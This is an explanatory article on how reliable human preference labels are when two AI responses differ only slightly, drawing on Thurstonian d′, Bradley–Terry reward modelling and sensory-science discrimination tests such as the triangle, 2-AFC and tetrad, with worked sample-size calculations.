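# Collecting reliable human judgments when two AI responses differ only slightly

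## What a preference label measures and why close pairs are hard

A preference label records which of two AI responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers of language models collect these labels because many requests, such as for a poem or a tactful email, have no single correct answer. They use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score predicting how good people would find it. Then they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

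Preference labels are least reliable when the two responses are about equally good. People disagree about which is better, and the same person may give a different answer a week later. Sensory scientists have long had this problem when comparing similar biscuits or soft drinks, and they have developed tests, sample-size calculations and checks for false answers to deal with it. Whether those methods would give a reward model a more reliable signal for the same money depends first on what a single label contains.

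### From a choice to a score

In the simplest version of the task, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and must pick one. Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, shows how much annotation interfaces vary. A public leaderboard offered a tie button, while an early version of Anthropic's Claude was trained on ratings from an eight-point scale with no midpoint. Nearly everyone then reduces the answer to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response, so the resulting data doesn't distinguish a strong preference from near-indifference.

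The reward model learns from these records through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability. Write g for the reward gap, the score of A minus the score of B. Then

P(annotator chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

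Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.3. The gap is 0.9, and the formula gives a 71% chance that an annotator chooses A. The training loss is −ln 0.71, or 0.34, if the annotator chooses A, and −ln 0.29, or 1.24, if the annotator chooses B. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, and the push on the gap equals one minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. A vote for A therefore pushes the gap wider by 0.29, while a vote for B pushes it narrower by 0.71. If 71 of a hundred annotators chose A, the pushes would cancel and the gap would stay at 0.9.

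The gap estimates how a vote would split, expressed as log-odds. But most pairs never get a hundred votes, and a pair with a single label has no other labels to offset an error. Training widens the gap in whichever direction that label points, and only the labels on other, similar pairs limit how far. For a pair whose true gap is 0.1, the formula gives a 52.5% chance that a label favors the better response, so nearly half of single labels on such pairs point the wrong way.

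### Noisy impressions and d′

The Bradley–Terry model describes how often people choose A, but it doesn't explain why the same choice can come out differently. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone had proposed an explanation in 1927. As Hamilton and colleagues describe his model, each item produces an impression equal to its true strength plus an error, and the judge picks whichever item made the stronger impression on that occasion. Thurstone assumed that the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

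This gives a natural unit for closeness. Take the distance between the true strengths of the two responses and divide it by the standard deviation of one person's impression of one response. The result is d′ ("d-prime"). At a d′ of 1, the better response sits one standard deviation above the worse one. The judge compares two impressions, each with its own independent error, and the variances of independent errors add up, so the difference between the impressions has a standard deviation of √2 in these units. Hence

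P(choose the better) = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, gives this formula for the two-alternative forced choice (2-AFC), in which an assessor picks the sample with more of a stated quality, such as sweetness. A forced binary choice between AI responses has the same form if "better" can stand in for "sweeter", which is a large thing to grant. The formula also takes both responses to be equally noisy. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) sets out the general version, with a separate standard deviation for each item. A rambling answer that strikes the reader differently each time would pull the choice towards 50–50 even if its average quality stayed the same.

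Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry give almost the same preference probabilities. Cook (2010), in *Normal approximation to logistic distribution*, found that the cumulative logistic curve, which underlies Bradley–Terry, never differs by more than about 0.017 from a cumulative normal curve with standard deviation 1.6. With a standard deviation of 1.70, the largest difference is below 0.01. On that scaling, a reward gap is about 1.2 times d′.

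| d′ | Chooses the better response (Thurstone) | Same, from Bradley–Terry with a gap of 1.2 × d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 57.0% | 57.4% |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 64.6% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| 1.5 | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 97.3% |

Hamilton and colleagues show that Thurstone's model yields Bradley–Terry exactly if the impressions follow a Gumbel distribution. This is a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many small sensations, whereas the normal curve describes their average. No one could tell the two distributions apart from a preference dataset of ordinary size. In practice, a result that a sensory scientist states in d′ can be translated directly into a reward gap.

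A pair is close when the difference in quality between its two responses is small compared with the noise in a single judgment. At a d′ of 0.5, more than a third of labels mark the worse response as "chosen", and nothing in the record distinguishes them from the correct ones.

### Why annotators disagree

Thurstone's model attributes disagreement to a single source, the noise inside a person. Perception researchers isolate this noise by showing people the identical item twice. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* justifies this design on the grounds that the item has not changed, so any change in the answer must come from within the person. If the noise is random, collecting more judgments averages it out, but it may not be entirely random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that an annotator's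 state shifts during the work and biases the labels systematically. Averaging does not remove a bias that a whole batch of labels shares.

People judge some questions more consistently than others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later saw some of the pairs again in reversed order. The paper reports that their ratings were highly stable. This suggests that some of the inconsistency in preference judgments comes from the question being asked and would shrink if the question changed. It does not show that preferences are stable, since the annotators were rating similarity.

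Annotators also disagree because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It counted a pair as split if annotators chose opposite sides, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split. In samples of the split pairs, the most common cause was length, because some annotators wanted the detail and others did not. Outright errors in a response played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

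Votes on a pair can split evenly even when every annotator has a clear preference. Suppose half the annotators favour the long answer and would choose it nine times in ten, while the other half favour the short one just as firmly. The vote comes out 50–50, as it would if everyone chose at random. Asking the same people again separates the two cases, because the divided group repeats its answers 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while people choosing at random do so 50% of the time. Adding more annotators would only measure the split more precisely.

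A Bradley–Terry reward model does not by itself distinguish pairs on which annotators agree from pairs on which they are divided. Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref's majority labels, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On pairs where no annotator had opposed the majority, it gave its preferred response an average 79% chance of winning; on the divided pairs it gave 80%. Training on every individual vote lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, but the model still failed to distinguish the two kinds of pairs.

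Finally, the annotator may have no preference at all. A forced binary choice still produces a label, which then depends on some habit, such as picking the response on the left or the longer one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls such answers "non-attitudes", a term from survey research. Forced choices make it hard to know how common they are, but when ties are allowed, annotators often call one where a colleague sees a winner. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged 120 pairs with ties allowed. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a response. A forced choice would have recorded each of those ties as a preference. When both annotators picked a response, they mostly picked the same one.

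### Ten people, asked twice

The most direct recent evidence on hesitant choices comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), although its purpose was to test whether people like it when an assistant draws on stored facts about them. Participants compared two responses to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal memories and one without, and answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

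They preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 cases (68%). This included 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where the first answer was "much better" and 17 of the 29 (59%) where it was "slightly better". The researchers judged the "slightly better" answers too inconsistent to use, so they fitted and tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

Thurstone's model would predict a difference in this direction, but the sample is too small to establish that the difference is real. The exact binomial method that Christensen describes gives 95% confidence intervals of 39% to 76% for the "slightly" cases and 59% to 86% for the "much" cases. The 15-point difference has an interval of roughly −7 to +37 points. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 75 answers as independent when all of them came from the same ten people.

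Two features of the design also make the result harder to interpret. The paper counts a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a failure to repeat the choice, and does not separate it from switching sides, which is a much larger change of mind. And for each participant, a language model had screened about a hundred candidate pairs and kept the fifteen with the largest substantive differences. Annotators were therefore finding two visibly different texts almost equally good, rather than struggling to see any difference.

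Repeat agreement of 58.6% sounds barely better than chance, and it understates how good the individual answers are, because noise enters twice. If a person favours one response with probability p on each occasion, the two answers match when both go one way or both go the other, so the agreement rate a is p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For the "slightly" cases, a is 0.586, which gives a p of about 0.71 and a d′ of about 0.8. For the "much" cases, p is 0.85 and d′ is 1.4. The confidence interval for the "slightly" cases converts to a d′ anywhere from 0 to about 1.6, so 0.8 is only a rough estimate.

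The conversion holds only if every pair is equally hard and the two sessions are independent. Pairs surely vary in difficulty. If some were certain and the rest pure coin tosses, the average p would only equal a, so the true average for the "slightly" cases lies between 0.59 and 0.71, and the formula gives the upper end. The sessions aren't independent if people remember their answers from three days before, which raises agreement without any preference behind it. A fixed lean towards one side of the screen has the same effect when the responses stay in the same order. *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, a study of speech, allows for such a lean by fitting a bias term alongside the noise, but the simple formula has no such term. Ties have the opposite effect, because any repeat that landed on "about the same" made a, and so p, look too low.

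The arithmetic also shows that a model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which people repeat their own judgments. Repeating a judgment involves a person's noise twice, but a model that always names the response the person favours on balance is scored against only one noisy judgment, so its limit is p, somewhere between 74% and 85%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% at which people repeated themselves, as though that were the limit. The same distinction applies to agreement between people. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound for a model and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the distance.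 If the pairs were all about equally hard, the bound would be nearer 83%, and most of the distance would remain.

After quality checks, the researchers in the memory study had 821 judgments, but they built and tested their models on only 291. The other 530, nearly two thirds, were ties and "slightly better" answers. If a "slightly better" answer identifies the favoured response about seven times in ten, it is weak evidence, and discarding it to get a clean dataset wastes part of the labelling budget. A buyer with a fixed budget could instead spend that money on repeat judgments of the doubtful pairs, or on a different question that people answer more consistently.

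## Choosing the question: can people tell the responses apart, or which is better?

A drinks company that cuts the sugar in a recipe needs to know whether customers can taste the change and whether they mind it. Sensory scientists test these separately, using a discrimination test to measure whether people can tell two products apart and a preference test to measure which one they like better. Annotators who compare AI responses are almost always asked only which one they prefer. When they contradict themselves on a close pair, researchers can't tell from their answers whether they missed the difference or noticed it and didn't care.

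A discrimination test could, in principle, separate those cases. It also has a right answer, unlike the question "which do you like?" Whether either advantage carries over from soft drinks to AI responses depends on how the tests work.

### Seven discrimination tests

Let A be the original drink and B a slightly sweeter version.

| Test | What the assessor tastes | The question | Right by guessing | Quality named? | Open to response bias? |
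|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC | One A, one B | Which is sweeter? | 1/2 | Yes | No |
| 3-AFC | Two A, one B | Which is sweetest? | 1/3 | Yes | No |
| Triangle | Two of one, one of the other | Which is the odd one out? | 1/3 | No | No |
| Duo-trio | A reference cup, then one A and one B | Which matches the reference? | 1/2 | No | No |
| Tetrad | Two A, two B | Which cups form matching pairs? | 1/3 | No | No |
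| Same–different | Two cups, either alike or not | Same or different? | Not fixed | No | Yes |
| A-not-A | A, to learn it, then single cups | Is this A? | Not fixed | No | Yes |

The triangle test and the 3-AFC can present an assessor with the same three cups. In a triangle test, the assessor picks the odd cup, guessing if unsure, and the organiser uses all six serving orders (AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA, BAB and ABB) equally often. In a 3-AFC, the assessor might instead pick the sweetest cup. If B is sweeter, the organiser can use only the three orders with a single B, because two Bs would leave no single right answer. The chance of guessing correctly is one third in both tests. It is also one third in the tetrad, where the assessor sorts four cups into two matching pairs, because any given cup has three possible partners and only one is correct.

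ISO 5495 (2005), the International Organization for Standardization's standard on paired comparison, governs the 2-AFC and applies only to relatively homogeneous products. The test shows which product has more of a named attribute, but not how much more, and two drinks that don't differ detectably in sweetness may still differ in other ways. ISO 4120 covers the triangle test. Its third edition, *Sensory analysis — Methodology — Triangle test* (2021), extended the standard beyond food and drink and added guidance on Thurstone's model, alongside an older "guessing model" in which each assessor either detects the difference for certain or guesses. *Standard Practice for Estimating Thurstonian Discriminal Distances* (2020), from the standards body ASTM, covers every test in the table except the tetrad. Its conversion tables let a company compare last year's triangle test with this year's 2-AFC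 in units of d′.

The same–different and A-not-A tests have no fixed chance rate because the result depends partly on how readily a person says "different". Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, attribute this to two kinds of personal standard. In an A-not-A test, an assessor may choose a point on a scale, such as sweetness, and call everything beyond it "not A". In a same–different test, people usually set a minimum for how big a difference has to feel before they call it "different". Both standards vary between people and drift within one person. Practice doesn't seem to stop people from using a minimum difference. In one experiment they review, four judges each did more than 2,000 same–different tests on weak salt water, and all four were still using one at the end.

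The remedy is to include samples that are the same and count the false alarms. Suppose an assessor calls 68% of the B cups "not A", but also 30% of the A cups. Converting both percentages to positions on a bell curve and subtracting gives a d′ of about 1. A more cautious assessor with an equally good palate might call only 39% of the B cups and 10% of the A cups "not A". The hit rate falls by nearly half, but d′ is still about 1. "Which is sweeter?" avoids the problem because the assessor compares the cups with each other instead of with a private standard.

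### Why it helps to name the quality

Suppose the three cups in a triangle test produce sweetness impressions of 4.0 and 5.2 (both A) and 5.9 (B). An assessor who knows to look for sweetness correctly picks the cup with the highest value. Christensen calls this strategy skimming. An assessor who knows only that one cup is different has to compare the distances between impressions. The first two are 1.2 apart and the last two only 0.7 apart, so this assessor takes the 5.2 and 5.9 cups for the matching pair and wrongly picks the 4.0 cup, even though the impressions are the same.

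The number of judgments this requires depends on the size of the difference. The triangle and duo-trio figures come from ASTM, and the others follow from Thurstone's model.

| d′ | 2-AFC | 3-AFC | Duo-trio | Triangle | Tetrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 48% | 52% | 36% | 38% |
| 1 | 76% | 63% | 58% | 42% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 77% | 66% | 51% | 64% |
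| 2 | 92% | 87% | 75% | 60% | 78% |

The row for 0.5 matters most for close pairs. Naming the quality raises the 2-AFC score to fourteen points above chance, while scores on the duo-trio and triangle tests are barely above chance. Christensen notes that the curves for those two tests are flat where the difference is zero, so the smaller the difference, the worse they compare with the 2-AFC.

The tetrad detects differences better than the triangle at the same chance rate, though it requires a fourth sample. A "specified" tetrad tells judges which quality to compare, but *Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test* (Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul, 2013) describes its theoretical advantage over the 2-AFC as slight, and the extra samples add noise. If tasting four samples makes judgments less reliable, reading four long responses presumably does too.

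### The nondiscriminators who could discriminate

Food scientists observed the effect of the instructions before they could explain it. In data that Byer and Abrams published in 1953, people who had picked the wrong cup in a triangle test then identified the stronger sample more often than chance would predict. Under the guessing model, they should have done no better than chance, because the model assumes that someone who picks the wrong cup can't tell the samples apart. In 1970 Gridgeman named this the "paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators".

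The Dutch psychologist Jan Frijters solved the puzzle in 1979 in *The Paradox of Discriminatory Nondiscriminators Resolved*. The two tasks have the same chance rate, but finding the most intense sample is easier because the person already knows in which direction it differs, as his *Obituary* (2022) in *Chemical Senses* explains. The assessors had noisy impressions in both tasks, and asking for the most intense sample made better use of them.

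Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, then tested the explanation on smells. Eighteen employees of a poultry research institute sniffed sets of three paper strips dipped in a fragrance chemical at different strengths. They worked through the same sets three times, looking for the odd strip, the strongest strip and the weakest strip. Averaged over the six strengths, they were right 47% of the time about the odd strip, 64% about the strongest and 66% about the weakest. (For the last two instructions Frijters scored only the sets that had a single correct answer.)

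If Frijters was right, converting each score to d′ with the formula for its own task should remove the gap, and it nearly did. For every tenfold change in concentration, d′ rose by 3.90 under the odd-one-out instruction and by 3.56 under the other two, a difference well within the sampling error. The experiment was too small to show that the two rates are equal, and a true difference of a quarter would still fit the data. Everyone did the odd-one-out task first, so practice could explain the better scores on the later tasks, but it should also have raised d′ there, and d′ was slightly lower.

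Forced choice doesn't remove every kind of bias. Frijters included some sets of three identical strips. When asked to pick the strongest, people chose the first strip 46 times out of 108 and the last 22 times. Frijters attributed this to the nose tiring. *Probabilistic Models for Sequential Taste Effects in Triadic Choice* (Ennis and O'Mahony, 1995) built such order and position effects into models of the triangle test and the 3-AFC. Using every serving order equally often keeps such a bias from favoring either product, but the bias still adds noise.

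### Where a preference question fits

An experiment with drinking water suggests that "Which is better?" can detect a small difference more reliably than the triangle test, though neither question names a quality to judge. In *Preference can be more powerful than detection of oddity* (1992), people tasted three samples, two of distilled water and one of tap water. They chose the tap water as the one they preferred more consistently than they identified it as the odd one out. The guessing model predicts that preference would be the noisier answer, because people who notice no difference should have random preferences, and people who do notice one might still prefer either water.

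In *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity*, Geelhoed, Ennis and MacRae repeated the task with extra conditions and attributed the result to the same decision rules. A taster who wants the nicest water can skim for it, just as an assessor in a 3-AFC skims for sweetness. When the researchers gave the preference task the same structure as the oddity task, preference judgments were no longer more consistent.

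This counts in favour of the forced binary choice, which already uses one person's impressions efficiently. Replacing it with a triangle test would lose information.

The weakness of asking which is better is that people may disagree about what counts as better, whereas they agree about what counts as sweeter. Geelhoed and colleagues fitted all their data very well by assuming that every taster had the same d′ and that 25% preferred distilled water to tap water. If d′ is 1 and tasters choose between the two waters, each picks their own favourite 76% of the time. Tap water then wins 0.75 × 76% + 0.25 × 24%, or 63% of the votes, the same share as if everyone preferred tap water and d′ were only 0.47. A reward model trained on those votes would learn a gap less than half as large as the difference each taster perceived.

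Differences in preference don't affect a triangle test, because the odd sample is the same whichever water a person likes. Running one alongside the preference question could therefore show whether people can't tell a pair apart or disagree about which is better. Asking the same people for their preference twice could also show this, without a third sample.

### Both questions about the same recordings

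Few experiments test both difference and preference on the same material. The most useful recent one concerns speech-enhancement systems, which remove background noise from recordings. The best systems now score so similarly on standard benchmarks that Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, tested whether listeners could hear any difference between them and whether they had a preference.

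Jepsen and Jensen ran 45 four-second clips of noisy speech through four systems: MP-SENet, MambAttention, MeanFlowSE and StoRM. They paired the systems' outputs with one another and with clean recordings of the same speech. This gave ten kinds of pair, and they used three of them for each clip. Ninety-two online volunteers who had passed a headphone check each did 30 triangle trials and 30 preference trials. In the preference trials, they heard two versions of a clip and chose the one they would rather listen to every day, or "No preference".

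Listeners got 1,775 of 2,541 triangle trials right, or 70%, against a chance rate of 33%. They beat chance on average for every kind of pair, from 83% for StoRM against the clean recording to 56% for MambAttention against MeanFlowSE. Even that hardest pair has a d′ of about 1.8 on the ASTM tables, so none of these pairs was especially close by the standards of a sensory lab. Success rates varied more by clip than by pair of systems, from 34% on one clip to 100% on another. Each clip had about 56 triangle answers, so chance alone would not explain such a wide range.

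Listeners stated a preference in 68% of trials. Jepsen and Jensen call this slightly less than the rate of discrimination, but the two percentages aren't really comparable. Someone who hears no difference would still get a third of the triangle tests right by luck, but we don't know how often that person would click "No preference", because the experiment included no identical pairs.

The direction of the preferences is more informative. Listeners preferred both MambAttention and the clean recordings to the other three systems. They had no clear favourite among those three, although they could tell them apart. On average, they liked MambAttention as much as the clean recordings, even though they distinguished the two in at least 56% of triangle trials. The averages can't separate listeners who were indifferent from listeners with opposite tastes. However, Jepsen and Jensen find that some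 pairs drew frequent preferences without a consistent winner, which looks more like divided taste.

Jepsen and Jensen also checked whether automatic quality measures could stand in for listeners. The best predictor of discrimination, a version of SQUIM that estimates intelligibility without a clean reference, had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the triangle results. PESQ, which speech researchers have used for decades, had a correlation of 0.05. The comparison somewhat favors SQUIM, because PESQ needs the clean recording as a reference, so they had to drop the pairs that contained one, including the pair that was easiest to tell apart. Another automatic measure, SCOREQ, had a correlation of 0.75 with the direction of preference.

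The listening conditions were uncontrolled, and different kinds of pair used different clips, so comparisons between the kinds are rough. Neither problem undermines the main result that hearing a difference and having a preference did not always go together within a single experiment.

### Two texts always look different

The gap between telling samples apart and judging which is better is wider with text, because two AI responses to the same prompt almost never use the same words. If a triangle test contained one response twice and another once, an annotator could find the odd one by matching the opening words, without forming an opinion of either response. Nearly everyone would be right, so a pair of equally good answers would get the same near-perfect score as a pair with one brilliant answer and one useless one. Wichchukit and O'Mahony restrict difference tests to samples that people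 can confuse, and d′ has no meaningful value when nobody confuses them.

To stop annotators from finding the odd response by matching words, a test could use two separately generated responses from one model and one from another, then ask which of the three came from a different model. The two responses from the same model would differ, just as two cups from the same batch of a drink are never quite identical. This test measures whether the models have recognisably different styles, which might be useful to a developer who has replaced a model with a cheaper version and wants to know whether users would notice. But an annotator could succeed by noticing that one model uses more bullet points. The result also describes the two models, whereas training a reward model requires labels on individual responses.

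Those labels also need to show which response is better. Correctly identifying B as the odd one out in a triangle test doesn't show whether B is better or worse, even if annotators do it every time.

The triangle test is a poor replacement for preference labels on text, and collecting more judgments wouldn't help. Detection tests are more likely to work for audio, images and video, where two outputs can be so alike that a person might not be able to tell them apart. Examples are speech from two settings of a synthesiser, or the same picture before and after compression.

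For text, the more promising idea to borrow is naming the quality to compare. "Which response is more formal?" is a 2-AFC question, and people can agree on the answer even if they disagree about whether formality is good. Similarly, annotators' votes split over length in Zhang and colleagues' samples, but they would probably have agreed on which response was longer.

Annotators who choose an overall winner decide for themselves how much tone and accuracy each count, but a developer who asks only about those named qualities has to decide how to weigh them. ISO's restriction to relatively homogeneous products is a sensible guide to when asking about a named quality will work. A question about tone suits two drafts of the same email in different tones much better than two answers that contradict each other on a point of fact, because the annotator's view of the facts is likely to affect the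 judgment of tone.

One could also ask people to identify a response. *Assessing the Bias of Preference, Detection, and Identification Measures of Discrimination Ability* compares three questions about a pair of products, each with its own biases: which do you prefer, are they the same or different, and which one is Brand X? For text, the Brand X question becomes "which of these is from the new model?", and it suits the same narrow purpose as the triangle test with fresh responses.

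### Detection as a filter

Even if a detection test can't replace the preference question, researchers could run it first. Dropping pairs of speech clips that people can't tell apart would keep meaningless labels out of the training data and save the cost of collecting them.

The objection follows from the nondiscriminators paradox. If a pair has a d′ of 1 and all listeners hear equally well and agree on what sounds better, 58% of them will pick the wrong clip in a single triangle trial. When those listeners judge the pair afresh, they will choose the better clip 76% of the time, exactly as often as the people who passed. Filtering them out therefore discards more than half of the labels without making the remaining ones more accurate.

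A filter works better when the pairs vary, but a single trial is still weak. Suppose half the pairs have no audible difference and the other half have a d′ of 2. One triangle trial per pair lets through a third of the pairs with no audible difference and 60% of the pairs with one. The share of pairs with an audible difference rises from 50% to 64%, but 40% of those pairs are lost, and each trial requires the listener to hear three clips. It makes more sense to filter pairs than people. Several listeners should test each pair, and this extra testing is worthwhile only if the developer plans to collect many preference labels on that pair, or on others made the same way. For speech, an automatic measure such as SQUIM would be a less laborious first filter, provided someone had checked it against listeners on similar material.

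Market researchers have tried to filter people rather than pairs. One method, described in the trade magazine Quirk's, is to ask for the same preference twice and treat people who switch as unable to discriminate. The analyst assumes that an equal number of nondiscriminators were consistent by luck, and subtracts that number from the consistent answers. In the magazine's example, only 36% of the sample could discriminate, and an estimated 63% of those preferred product A. Quirk's questions the assumption because some respondents may switch on purpose to even things up. A more serious problem is that the method, like the guessing model, divides people into those who can tell the products apart and those who can't. Thurstone's model has no such groups, and a person with a real but modest preference will sometimes switch.

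Other designs combine the two questions in one sitting. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues (2018) tested three such designs with 90 consumers, using two versions of a snack chip and two of a fruit drink. Some people who told the samples apart still expressed no preference, as did some who did not tell them apart. Showing three samples at once can also distort people's preferences. *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference test* concerns a tendency to mark down whichever sample differs most from the other two, and an annotator who has just searched for the odd one out seems likely to show this bias.

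For text, a filter question would have to ask about differences that matter, since the wording always differs. "Is there any difference between these responses that you would care about?" is a reasonable question, but it is still a same–different test in which each annotator sets their own threshold, and some will care about every difference. Correcting for that requires control pairs that differ only in trivial wording, to measure how often each annotator says yes regardless. Annotators also have to read both responses to answer the filter question, and it then takes little extra effort to ask which response is better and accept "no preference" as an answer.

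## Working out how many judgments are needed

Before running a discrimination test, a sensory scientist decides how small a difference is worth finding and calculates how many judgments are needed to find it. The usual target is a statistical power of 80%, which means the test will detect a difference of that size, if it exists, four times in five. The same calculation applies to comparisons of AI responses. When the difference is small, some tests require more than thirty times as many judgments as others.

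### From d′ to the share of right answers

Each test has a psychometric function, a formula that converts d′ into the probability of a correct answer. Christensen gives the functions for four of the tests. In them, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z.

2-AFC: P = Φ(d′/√2)

3-AFC: P = ∫ φ(z − d′) Φ(z)² dz, over all z

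Duo-trio: P = Φ(d′/√2) Φ(d′/√6) + [1 − Φ(d′/√2)] [1 − Φ(d′/√6)]

Triangle: P = 2 ∫ φ(z) [Φ(d′√(2/3) − z√3) + Φ(−d′√(2/3) − z√3)] dz, over z from 0 upwards

In the 3-AFC formula, z is how sweet the sweeter cup seems, and Φ(z)² is the chance that both of the other cups seem less sweet. In the triangle formula, z reflects how far apart the two identical cups seem. The first Φ term is the chance that the odd cup stands out as sweeter than both, and the second is the chance that it stands out as less sweet.

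Those two terms explain why the triangle test is so poor at detecting small differences. Making the odd cup slightly sweeter raises the chance that it stands out as sweeter than the others, but lowers the chance that it stands out as less sweet by almost the same amount. Near d′ = 0 the changes cancel, so the curve starts out flat. Something similar happens in the duo-trio, where the assessor is right if two comparisons (which cup is sweeter, and which cup the reference is nearer to) are both correct or both wrong. In a 2-AFC, making the sweeter cup even sweeter only raises the chance of a correct answer, so there is no such cancellation.

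Ennis, Ennis and colleagues derived the function for the tetrad in *Thurstonian models for variants of the method of tetrads* (1998):

Tetrad: P = 1 − 2 ∫ φ(z) [2Φ(z)Φ(z − d′) − Φ(z − d′)²] dz, over all z

The tetrad's curve is also flat at d′ = 0, but it rises twice as fast as the triangle's. For small differences, the gain over guessing is roughly 0.28 × d′ in the 2-AFC and 3-AFC, 0.18 × d′² in the tetrad, and 0.09 × d′² in the triangle and duo-trio. Halving d′ therefore halves the gain in a 2-AFC but cuts it to a quarter in a triangle test. The number of judgments needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so it rises about fourfold for the 2-AFC and about sixteenfold for the triangle.

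### A sample size, step by step

Suppose a company wants to detect a d′ of 0.5 with 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The test is one-sided, because only a score above the guessing rate counts as evidence. For the 2-AFC, the calculation goes like this:

1. At a d′ of 0.5, assessors are right Φ(0.354) = 63.8% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so the gap is 0.138.
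2. If everyone guesses, one answer has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. To keep false alarms to 5%, the pass mark must sit 1.645 standard errors above 50%, which is 1.645 × 0.5/√n = 0.822/√n.
3. If d′ really is 0.5, one answer has a standard deviation of √(0.638 × 0.362) = 0.481. For 80% of experiments to pass, the mark must sit 0.842 standard errors below 63.8%, which is 0.404/√n.
4. Both margins have to fit inside the gap, so (0.822 + 0.404)/√n = 0.138. Solving for n gives 79 judgments.

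For the triangle test, the guessing rate is 33.3% and assessors with a d′ of 0.5 are right 35.6% of the time. The margins are about the same size as before, at 0.775 and 0.403, but the gap between the two rates is only 0.0225, so the test needs more than 2,700 judgments.

| Test | Right by guessing | Right at d′ = 0.5 | Judgments | Samples tasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC | 50.0% | 63.8% | 79 | 158 |
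| 3-AFC | 33.3% | 48.3% | 65 | 195 |
| Specified tetrad | 16.7% | 29.9% | 58 | 232 |
| Tetrad | 33.3% | 37.8% | 711 | 2,844 |
| Triangle | 33.3% | 35.6% | 2,743 | 8,229 |
| Duo-trio | 50.0% | 52.2% | 3,093 | 9,279 |

These figures use the exact psychometric functions but approximate the binomial distribution with a normal curve. The exact binomial calculation gives 82 judgments for the 2-AFC instead of 79. It also shows that adding a judgment can lower the power. With 82 judgments the pass mark is 49 and the power is 81%, but with 83 the pass mark rises to 50 and the power falls to 79%. Christensen shows a larger drop for a triangle test at a d′ of 0.9, where 297 judgments give 80.2% power and 300 give 77.4%. The power is consistently above 80% only from 318 judgments upwards. Rounding up to a convenient number can therefore take the power below the target, so it is worth checking the exact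 power. The free R package *sensR* (Christensen and Brockhoff, 2023) calculates it for every test in the table except the specified tetrad.

For a small difference, a forced choice on a named quality is among the most powerful of these tests. The 3-AFC and the specified tetrad, in which the assessor picks the two strongest of four samples, need fewer judgments than the 2-AFC but more samples. Because annotators have to read every sample, the 2-AFC requires the least reading of any test in the table.

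Asking "Which response is better?" is just as efficient as long as annotators agree on what they want. In that case, 21 judgments are enough if every annotator has a d′ of 1. If a quarter of them want the opposite, the better-liked response gets only 63% of the votes, as in the drinking-water experiment, and about 90 judgments are needed.

The calculation is useful when many judgments address one question, such as whether a new model is more concise than the old one, or whether annotators can hear the difference between two settings of a speech synthesiser. Collecting 79 labels on every close pair in a training set is impractical, but the calculation also shows how little a developer can learn about a single close pair from three or four labels.

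### The tetrad in practice

The tetrad's advantage over the triangle was shown in theory before anyone tested it on a large scale. Compusense's *Recent advances in sensory science* (2016) reproduces sample sizes from a 2011 power analysis by Ennis and Jesionka, for the same error rate and power as above. At a d′ of 1, the tetrad requires 65 judgments and the triangle 220. At 1.25 the figures are 34 and 102, and at 1.5 they are 20 and 57. The tetrad therefore needs about a third as many judgments as the triangle, and this fraction shrinks as the difference gets smaller, to close to a quarter at a d′ of 0.5.

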